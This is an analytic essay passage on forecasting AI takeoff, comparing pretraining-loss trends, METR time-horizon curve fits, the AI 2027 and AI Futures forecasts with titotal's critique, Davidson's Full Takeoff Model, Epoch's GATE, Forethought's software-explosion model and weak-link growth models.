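There is good independent evidence that the curve moves. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed compute budget, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues infer faster progress from time horizons, about 3.5-fold a year with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37, but their figure includes improvements made after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more.

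Patel and Han scored their models on benchmarks because they thought losses on a fixed text could not be compared between models trained on different data. The same objection applies to OpenAI's graph. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations in a run, a hundred-millionth of what GPT-5 would have needed to stay on trend, and they expect careful data selection to matter less for large models.

They also argue that the main value of new model designs was to make larger training runs possible. Older designs became unstable or ran out of memory as they grew. If so, the distinction between a curve bending and a curve moving is partly artificial. An old method's curve would have bent upwards or stopped at some scale, and researchers kept the overall trend smooth by replacing the method before that happened.

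Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that movement of the compute-returns curve matters more than its shape. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, many with far less. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out additional compute as the cause of the speed-up and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. These results concern abilities on measurable tasks, not pretraining loss, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version of METR's findings.

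So uneven compute growth and better methods can explain the break in OpenAI's record even if the scaling law has the right shape. OpenAI could help test this cheaply by using its 2026 methods to train a model with the same amount of compute as GPT-4. Any improvement over GPT-4's loss would come from better methods shifting the curve, and the rest of the gap to the newest models would come from additional compute or from methods that help more at larger scale.

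The cause matters because a backlog of research runs out, whereas a contribution from AI could grow as the models improve. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, and expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, loss would reach 0.70 in under five months at the rate since February 2026, in about a year at the average rate since 2022, and in almost three years at the slow line's rate. It would never reach 0.70 if that is the floor.

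## Choosing a trend curve for the length of tasks AI can do

Loss is an uncertain guide to research ability, so many forecasters extrapolate the time horizon instead. To estimate it, METR times skilled humans on a set of mostly software tasks, gives an AI system the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, H is the time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the system succeeds half the time. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

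To forecast takeoff, a modeller picks the horizon at which AI could replace an AI company's programmers or researchers, then a curve that carries today's horizon up to that threshold. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about an hour. Three forms have competed to extend that record:

- Exponential: every doubling takes the same time.
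- Faster than exponential: each doubling takes less time than the one before.
- Levelling off: doublings take longer and longer, and the horizon approaches a ceiling.

### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. Its timelines model estimates when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of the model's two methods starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Of the model's two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic set the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks of 1.5 months and Eli Lifland set it at tasks of 10 years.

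Each forecaster gave a probability of about 40% to an exponential curve with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each gave about 40% more to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + 3.28 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on that date.

| 80% horizon (2,000 working hours a year) | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
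|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 8.6 months | 9 months |
| 8 hours | 5 | 18.4 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.5 months | 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 1 million years | 32.9 | 44 months | 148 months |
| Infinite | – | 45 months | Never |

The forecasters described this curve in words and code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the physicist and blogger titotal turned it into an equation:

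H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the length of the first doubling and α is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The exponent is negative, so H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. That date does not depend on the starting horizon or the threshold. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would need about 36 extra doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the accelerating curve, they would delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months. titotal reports that a Reddit user made this change in the forecasters' simulation and found that the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

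This is the earlier power curve, dA/dt = kA^p, with the horizon in place of A. A 10% cut per doubling corresponds to p = 1.15, and any positive cut gives a p above 1. The original model drew T₀ from a range with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months but fixed α at 10%. The horizon therefore became infinite in every draw on this branch, and the 80% interval for when this happened was roughly 25 to 90 months away.

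The infinity does limited harm to the forecast because the model stops using the curve at the threshold. The forecast is affected by how much sooner the accelerating curve reaches that threshold, which is 16 months for Jurkovic's and three years for Lifland's. A high threshold is meant to be cautious, but it also makes the forecast depend more on the curve's shape.

### titotal's critique and the forecasters' replies

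The forecasters' main conceptual reason for the accelerating curve was that long tasks require few skills beyond those needed for slightly shorter ones. They suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. This is consistent with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, since each gap is roughly six doublings and six successive 10% cuts shorten the doubling time by almost half. titotal doubts the premise because language models learn from examples and there are many more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones, but neither side had measurements to support its view.

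They also cited METR's finding that the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, twice the long-run pace. But a single speed-up does not show that doubling times will keep getting shorter. It could be a move to a faster exponential or, as METR had suggested, a one-time boost from training models to act as agents.

Another argument was that the horizon should eventually become infinite, because superhuman AI should be able to handle tasks of any length. An infinite horizon would not mean unlimited ability. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure that the horizon would become infinite. METR grades AI on its absolute success rate, and if that rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite however good the AI is.

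Finally, the forecasters argued for faster growth on the grounds that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal points out that this implies slower growth. If companies held older models longer before release, those models were finished earlier than a graph of release dates suggests, so the graph overstates growth. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The model adds the feedback loop from AI to AI research separately to every curve, so the loop is not on this list. Even the "exponential" version therefore grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. titotal ran the feedback formula backwards in time and found it implies that progress was more than 60% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI over those years was 3–30%.

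titotal's strongest evidence is a pair of curves, each with three fitted parameters, that match METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One is the AI 2027 curve with a first doubling of 0.39 years and a cut of 8.4% per doubling, and it reaches infinity after 4.6 years. On the other, which titotal calls "quadexp", the logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic in time. Its doublings also get shorter forever, but only in proportion to about 1/√n, and those times add up to infinity. In 2030, the first curve gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a few months. Both fit the data better than the curves the forecasters used, because adding the feedback from AI research compresses the AI 2027 curves further.

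Lifland disagreed with titotal on method but accepted several corrections. A new version of the model, released while titotal was finishing the critique, treats α as uncertain. Lifland also confirmed that a widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not come from the model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it. Some project members had been plotting new AI systems on that graph as weak evidence for the forecast.

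The project's other defence was that it preferred its second method, "benchmarks and gaps", which relies less on the horizon curve. That method estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then extrapolates the time horizon from there. The write-up fits an S-curve to RE-Bench scores with an assumed ceiling of 2.0, and notes that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 give similar results. As titotal observes, every ceiling tested is above the target score of 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. The code did not use this fit, but instead used dates the forecasters entered themselves, which Lifland said the fit had "informed".

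### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. It relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of the date, and then projects how fast effective compute will grow. This separates two causes of acceleration that the earlier model combined: long tasks may be easier to master than they look, and AI may speed up research.

Each doubling of the horizon requires some percentage increase in effective compute, and a parameter sets how much larger or smaller that percentage is than for the previous doubling. If the percentage stays constant, the horizon is a power law in effective compute, as in the main forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. If it shrinks by a constant factor with each doubling, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. If it grows, returns diminish. Users can choose any of the three, but the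 project favours a shrinking percentage.

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from a different treatment of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The project said these modelling changes had moved its views more than new data had.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how far the horizon trend will accelerate, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". It was also unclear which horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation. They therefore added two other ways to estimate when full automation will happen. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

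The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings and puts full automation in May 2028. Because the target is only a few doublings away, the forecast date depends less on the shape of the curve than it does when forecasting with time horizons.

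All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Their medians for full coding automation still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

Other formulas stayed the same in every run. The horizon requirement changes by one constant factor, so the model has no setting for a curve like quadexp, which accelerates forever without reaching infinity. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve whose upper limit lies above 100%. This limit reflects the project's view that AI will eventually do every coding task, since a limit of exactly 100% would always leave some for humans. The choice is reasonable, but it guarantees that full automation, the event the model is meant to date, arrives at some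 finite level of ability.

### A plateau from products of S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that its inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest, was on 6 June 2025. METR had reported an inflection point far in the future.

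Their main model treats ability as the product of two technologies:

H = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

*Base* is a language model's ability without special training in reasoning, and *reasoning* is what that training adds. Each follows its own S-curve over time. When one technology matures as another takes off, the product of their curves can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues prove that a simple product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last. In between, the growth rate falls as each technology matures.

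They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning will pass its own in June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
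| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

These errors are weak evidence about which form is right. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve by minimising this same error, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part models were fitted by maximising the likelihood of success on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. All the errors were also measured on the data used to fit the curves.

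The measure also gives the early models almost no weight. With horizons in minutes, a curve that put GPT-3's horizon at three minutes instead of the actual few seconds would add less than 0.6 to the error, while missing the newest model by 20 minutes would add 27. The single S-curve has the lowest error largely because it passes close to the last few points, where an exponential fitted to logarithms can easily be off by many minutes.

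Ge and colleagues say they wanted to offer a plausible alternative, not to prove a plateau. They acknowledge that their model assumes the trend will level off unless there is another breakthrough, and they leave others to judge whether there will be one.

### How the curves compare with METR's 2026 data

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models had horizons of at most about two hours in mid-2025, so the single S-curve can never go much above four hours. Estimates for newer models soon exceeded that ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released 2.5 months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks, but even its lower end is above the ceiling.

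The two-part model allows for a higher plateau. A seven-month doubling time would have taken the horizon from under three hours in November 2025 to about six in July 2026. Reasoning would then have been only about halfway to its own ceiling, so the horizon could level off at perhaps 15 hours at most.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and the plateau had not arrived. Supporters of S-curves can still add a third technology and move the inflection point later, but then the theory fits any record so far and doesn't predict when the slowdown will come.

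*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, also estimated that task length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the rest. METR's November figures do not yet show this slowdown.

The AI 2027 curve does not fit the new figures well either. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the 3.5-month doubling time of 2024–2025 should have fallen to about 2.1 months, and feedback from AI research should have shortened it further. Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months. Their estimate averages over many months and would be slow to show an acceleration, so a smaller reduction per doubling is still possible. But a faster exponential since 2024, one of the readings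 titotal proposed, fits the record at least as well.

METR's measurements are too rough to show which curve fits best. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March, METR (2026) calculated that errors in the human task times could make the leading 50% horizons about 30% too long, though it could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. A 30% error is about half a doubling, so it hardly changes a forecast date. It has a much larger effect on the trend's curvature, which depends on small differences between successive doubling times.

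The next table starts from a 27-hour horizon and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months. It uses the thresholds from *AI 2027*, although the forecasters chose those for the 80% horizon.

| Target horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 10 years | 23 months | 34 months | 53 months |
| Infinite | 36 months | Never | Never |

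The shape of the curve hardly matters any more if AI needs a horizon of only 1.5 months, but it changes the wait by two and a half years if AI needs a horizon of 10 years. The required horizon is now at least as important a source of uncertainty as the curve, and better measurements of AI's actual horizon would not reduce the uncertainty about what is required.

### The forecasts of November 2026

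On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated, as described earlier, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

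In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They focus on the "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

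| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each point on the capability index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
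| Exponential trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

None of the simple trends uses the time horizon. The dates differ by less than a year and a half, whereas METR's report moved Lifland's median by about three years. Over such a short extrapolation, the latest estimate of the speed of progress mattered more than the choice of curve.

The earliest date deserves the most caution. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the probability of so large a speed-up so soon at less than 4%. They updated the model by discarding the runs that did not match. This filtering can select unusual parameters, but it leaves the model's equations unchanged, and the error may be in the equations. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.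 They considered changes to both the parameters and the structure of the model, but reached no strong conclusion about which was at fault.

Anthropic's redactions also make the evidence behind the revision hard to check, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that the report was "missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate needs much more and better evidence. The blogger thezvi thinks the shift towards earlier dates is correct but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

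### Naam's objection from real work

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in actual research. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, using data the companies have published about their own staff's use of AI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. By Naam's estimates, the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is too long by a factor of more than 100.

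Some gap is unsurprising because benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can grade, and METR found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR's human completion times also come from programmers with general skills, and an expert who knows the project may work several times as fast.

A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If so, real work follows a different curve, and the delay gets longer with every doubling.

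The underlying data are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slightly slower than on METR's benchmark. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. At that pace, doubling would take a year and a half.

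The two horizons diverge because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve and lowers β from 1.0 to about 0.66. The calculation is rough because all four success rates are below 50%, so the 80% horizon lies well outside the data. As agents improved, researchers may also have given them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. Still, METR expects horizons at different success rates to follow similar trends, as they do on its benchmark, and this evidence suggests they may not in real research.

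The 50% horizon is the better guide when an agent's work is easy to check, because a lab can run several attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Reliability matters more for replacing human researchers altogether, and Naam's objection is stronger there. It is weaker against the November revisions, which start from the measured speed of progress rather than the length of tasks. Those revisions are more vulnerable to a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

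## What published takeoff models vary and what they hold fixed

When the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in November 2026, it filtered its model's runs without changing the equations. Other large takeoff models mostly work the same way, varying the inputs from draw to draw but applying the same equations to each.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023 in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, became the starting point for compute-centric forecasts of takeoff. Davidson assumes that the algorithms of 2020 could have trained an AI that does all cognitive tasks, given enough compute, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount required. He defines takeoff as the time effective compute takes to grow from the level at which AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to the level at which it can do 100%. He weights each task by what people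 earned from it in 2020.

At each time step, the model calculates

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

and an assumed curve converts the result into the share of tasks that AI can do. As *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out, this share enters three CES production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. The other inputs are capital, labour, effective compute and a general productivity term. The outputs determine how much capital, compute and automation the next time step starts with.

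Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 10^32 operations of training, with 2020 algorithms, to do 20% of tasks and 10^36 to do all of them. This gap is 10,000-fold, though Davidson considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. The evidence for its size is indirect. The link between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a roughly 100-fold gap. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and if two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, the gap is about 100,000-fold. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that several of these figures are lower bounds, so Davidson should use something close to the largest instead of averaging them.

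With the best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI never helps with research or production, and about five years if it does. Over 10,000 random draws, the median is 2.9 years and the 10th to 90th percentile range is 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Davidson notes that a one-line toy model gives almost the same speed-up from automation as the full simulation. In the toy model, x is the fraction of the journey that remains, falling from 1 to 0, and the speed of progress is 1/x instead of a constant 1. The last 80% of the journey then takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units of time instead of 0.8, which is 2.5 times as fast. This result depends heavily on the choice of 1/x. A takeoff that lasts 12 years at constant speed would last about seven if the speed were 1/√x, and about two and a half if it were 1/x². Some inputs to the full model change this relationship, such as how strongly unfinished tasks hold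 up the rest, but only in ways the CES formula allows.

### The inputs that mattered most

To rank the inputs, Davidson moved each one from a value that slows takeoff to a value that speeds it up, and kept the others fixed. These seven had the largest effect on takeoff speed, in order:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task.
2. The gap between that amount and the amount needed for 20% of tasks.
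3. The penalty for having more researchers work in parallel.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How much research slows down because of tasks that AI cannot yet do.
7. How far extra thinking time can replace training compute.

Lowering the median training requirement from about 10^36 operations to about 10^31 shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7 and moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2033. In a simple version without help from AI, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years, and crossing a 100-fold gap takes two to three. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argues for a larger penalty on parallel research, a change that by itself moves the most likely date of full automation from 2040 to 2045.

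Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which announced the model's website, describes the exercise as "a superficial sensitivity analysis". That description is fair because the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others. The reviewer therefore asked Davidson to average each input's effect over values of the other inputs and to test inputs in pairs.

Neither of those tests would vary the formulas, and the following stayed the same in every run:

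- Hardware and software multiply each other.
- CES functions combine the tasks.
- Research follows a law of the same type as Jones's, with returns that worsen near a ceiling.
- One rule determines how much compute each share of the tasks requires.
- Investment starts to grow faster at a single "wake-up" point, when AI can do about 6% of tasks.
- Abilities improve smoothly, and companies deploy new AI without delay.

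Davidson widened the simulated range by judgement to between 0.3 and 20 years, to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for delays in deployment. The slow end of the wider range is 67 times as long as the fast end, compared with 16 times in the simulated range.

### Two formulas that change the answer

The reviewer thought highly of the report but warned that its assumptions about functional form "could just be completely off". The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750, without knowing about electricity or aircraft.

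One of the reviewer's examples is multiplying hardware by software, which treats a better algorithm as worth the same factor at every scale. In one set of experiments on speech models, the avoidable loss of LSTMs, an older neural-network design, fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.167. For transformers the power was −0.197, so their advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.18. Going from 10^24 operations to 10^36 would increase that advantage about 150-fold, and three such advances would together add a factor of several million. A higher value for software returns could reproduce part of this gain, but not its growth with scale.

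The reviewer's calculation extends a single comparison over twelve orders of magnitude, so there is little reason to trust its numbers. A chess test in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* leaves even the direction unclear, because whether better algorithms help more at scale depends on whether the benefit is measured in compute or in rating points. The 2021 program Stockfish matched the 1998 program Fritz with 100 times less compute at a small scale and about 500 times less at a scale 100 times larger. But its lead at equal compute fell from about 1,000 rating points at the smaller scale to about 800 at the larger one.

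The other formula sets the compute that AI needs for each share of the tasks. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that Davidson interpolates between the requirements for 20% and 100%. Below 20%, the code extends the curve downwards using the same gap. A critic who read the code found that this has a strange consequence. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than they had thought, and changes no other belief:

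| Share of tasks AI can do | Operations needed, best guess | Operations needed if the hardest tasks are 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

AI can do the easiest 5% of tasks with a twelfth of the compute, and investors "wake up" about two and a half years sooner. The critic changed the rule so that the compute requirements for AI to do less than 20% of tasks stay fixed. With the same inputs, takeoff then lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6.

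Davidson's rule makes the stretch from zero to 20% half as long as the stretch from 20% to 100%, measured in orders of magnitude. Yet Davidson expected even the narrower range from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as long as the stretch from 20% to 100%. The rule still has some plausibility, since tasks that are spread out above 20% may be spread out below it too.

The critic also disputed one of the report's general lessons, that for AI of a given difficulty, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival. This follows in the model if only the gap changes. But whatever widens the gap may also make unfinished tasks a worse bottleneck and extra thinking time a poorer substitute for training. With all three changes, the same model gives a slower takeoff and a later arrival. Discussing each input at length cannot settle whether the inputs would change together or whether the equations combine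 them correctly. I think this is the stronger part of the critique, because it applies even if every best guess is right.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) presents a more elaborate economic model from Epoch AI, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. An imaginary planner, rather than a "wake-up" rule, determines investment by dividing the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise the long-run value of consumption. Users can change how strongly human tasks hold back automated ones, the returns to research, the cost of expanding quickly, hardware limits and the compute needed for full automation.

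*GATE* holds other parts of its structure fixed. Effective compute is a single number, the list of tasks never changes, a simple rule governs how tasks are automated as compute grows, and productivity does not grow outside AI. *GATE* acknowledges all of these as limitations.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) calls growth *explosive* if world output rises by more than 30% a year, which does not require a singularity. It reports that, with the default inputs, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70%.

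Potlogea and Ho do not believe their model's default forecast, which had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. It also had the planner investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, when the largest commitments at the time were around $500 billion. They therefore built three optional additions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who lose their tasks cannot move to others. With all three included, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation.

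This is a better test than changing the inputs alone, because it adds mechanisms that sceptics had proposed. But none of the additions changes the list of tasks or removes the route to full automation, and these two assumptions account for much of the explosion. Potlogea and Ho also worry that if they keep adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable, they may be forcing the model to give the answer they want.

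Potlogea and Ho explain that software in GATE can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. The model therefore cannot represent a software explosion in which the economy barely changes.

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review of the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar complaint. Greenblatt could not tell how the model handles the hardest questions about takeoff, such as how returns to software research fall near a limit and how AI gets better at research as training grows. As far as Greenblatt could see, the model's assumptions amount to ignoring superhuman performance. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation, and changing the inputs did not seem to close the gap. Greenblatt had spent only about three hours on the review and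 was unsure of this last point. If changing the inputs does not close the gap, the model's range leaves out outcomes that some well-informed people consider the most likely.

### Forethought's model of a software explosion

Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* dealt with a software explosion mostly outside the simulation. Davidson started with about a 50% chance of an explosion, based on image recognition data. Counting gains in ability as well as efficiency raised this to 85%. Davidson then lowered it to 70% because research needs experiments, and to 65% because some past software progress depended on ever-larger hardware. If an explosion happened, Davidson expected it to improve software by a factor of 100 to 1,000 before fading.

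The 2025 model that Davidson and Houlden built at Forethought turns these judgements into a simulation with three main inputs:

- Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast when AI takes over the research.
- The returns ratio r starts between 0.4 and 3.6.
- Software can improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches a ceiling.

This model gives an estimated 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do.

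The ranges are wide, but every run uses the same steady fall in r towards the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, when software is 46 times better than at the start. Progress stops accelerating at that point, having reached only 1.4 times its initial speed if λ is 1.

If r instead stays at 1.2 for half of the doublings and then falls steadily to zero at the same ceiling, acceleration continues until software is about 680,000 times better, and the speed peaks at eight times its initial value. All three inputs are the same in both cases. Data on past returns can help estimate where r starts, but they are almost no help in estimating how it falls near a ceiling that nobody has approached.

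### Agreement among growth models

Some economists and forecasters regard explosive growth as a robust prediction because many kinds of growth model produce it. Potlogea and Ho say the models produce it for a common reason, which is that investment can expand a workforce of AIs much faster than a human population grows. Citing 2023 work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, they add that growth could be explosive even if doubling all inputs only doubles output. If doubling inputs more than doubles output, for example because a larger workforce also produces more ideas, growth can accelerate.

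The simplest case needs one line of algebra. If machines can do every task, output is proportional to the stock of machines, Y = qK. When people reinvest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, growth is

growth rate = sq − d

Suppose two dollars of machines produce one dollar of output a year, so q is 0.5, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Output grows by 5% a year if people reinvest a fifth of it and by 35% if they reinvest four fifths. If machines become four times as productive, reinvesting a fifth is enough for 35% growth.

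The same equation can therefore give ordinary or explosive growth, as a technical note from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) points out. The feedback makes a large takeoff possible, but the takeoff's size also depends on investment, depreciation and whether land, energy or materials run short. The note cites the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, whose work compares many growth models of AI.

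The models' agreement shows that explosive growth does not require a particular saving rule or increasing returns. If machines can do all the work and investment can multiply them cheaply, it is hard to avoid fast growth by switching to another standard model.

Published takeoff models produce similar results partly because they share premises. They generally assume that AI can do all or nearly all tasks, that new tasks for humans do not appear quickly enough to matter, and that no scarce input stops the expansion early. Agreement among models that assume full automation does not make full automation more likely.

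Many takeoff models also share formulas, such as CES functions for production and Jones's power law for research. Li and colleagues, for example, add random timing and delays to takeoff but keep the power law. Agreement among models that share these formulas can't show what would happen with a curve those formulas can't produce.

### Weak links

Other growth models make similar assumptions and find that slowly improving tasks hold growth back. In these *weak-link* models, production again combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, and machines take over a task when they can do it more cheaply than people. But machines and people improve at different rates on different tasks, so even an automated task can improve slowly, and the scarcest tasks limit total output.

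With GATE's default substitution parameter of −0.65 (σ = 0.61), growth depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose tasks that initially account for 90% of costs improve by 30% a year and the rest improve by 2%. Output grows by 27% a year at first, by 16% after 12 years and by 4% after 25. The slower-improving tasks eventually reduce growth to 2% a year, but only after an explosion that raises output to about 50 times its starting level within 25 years.

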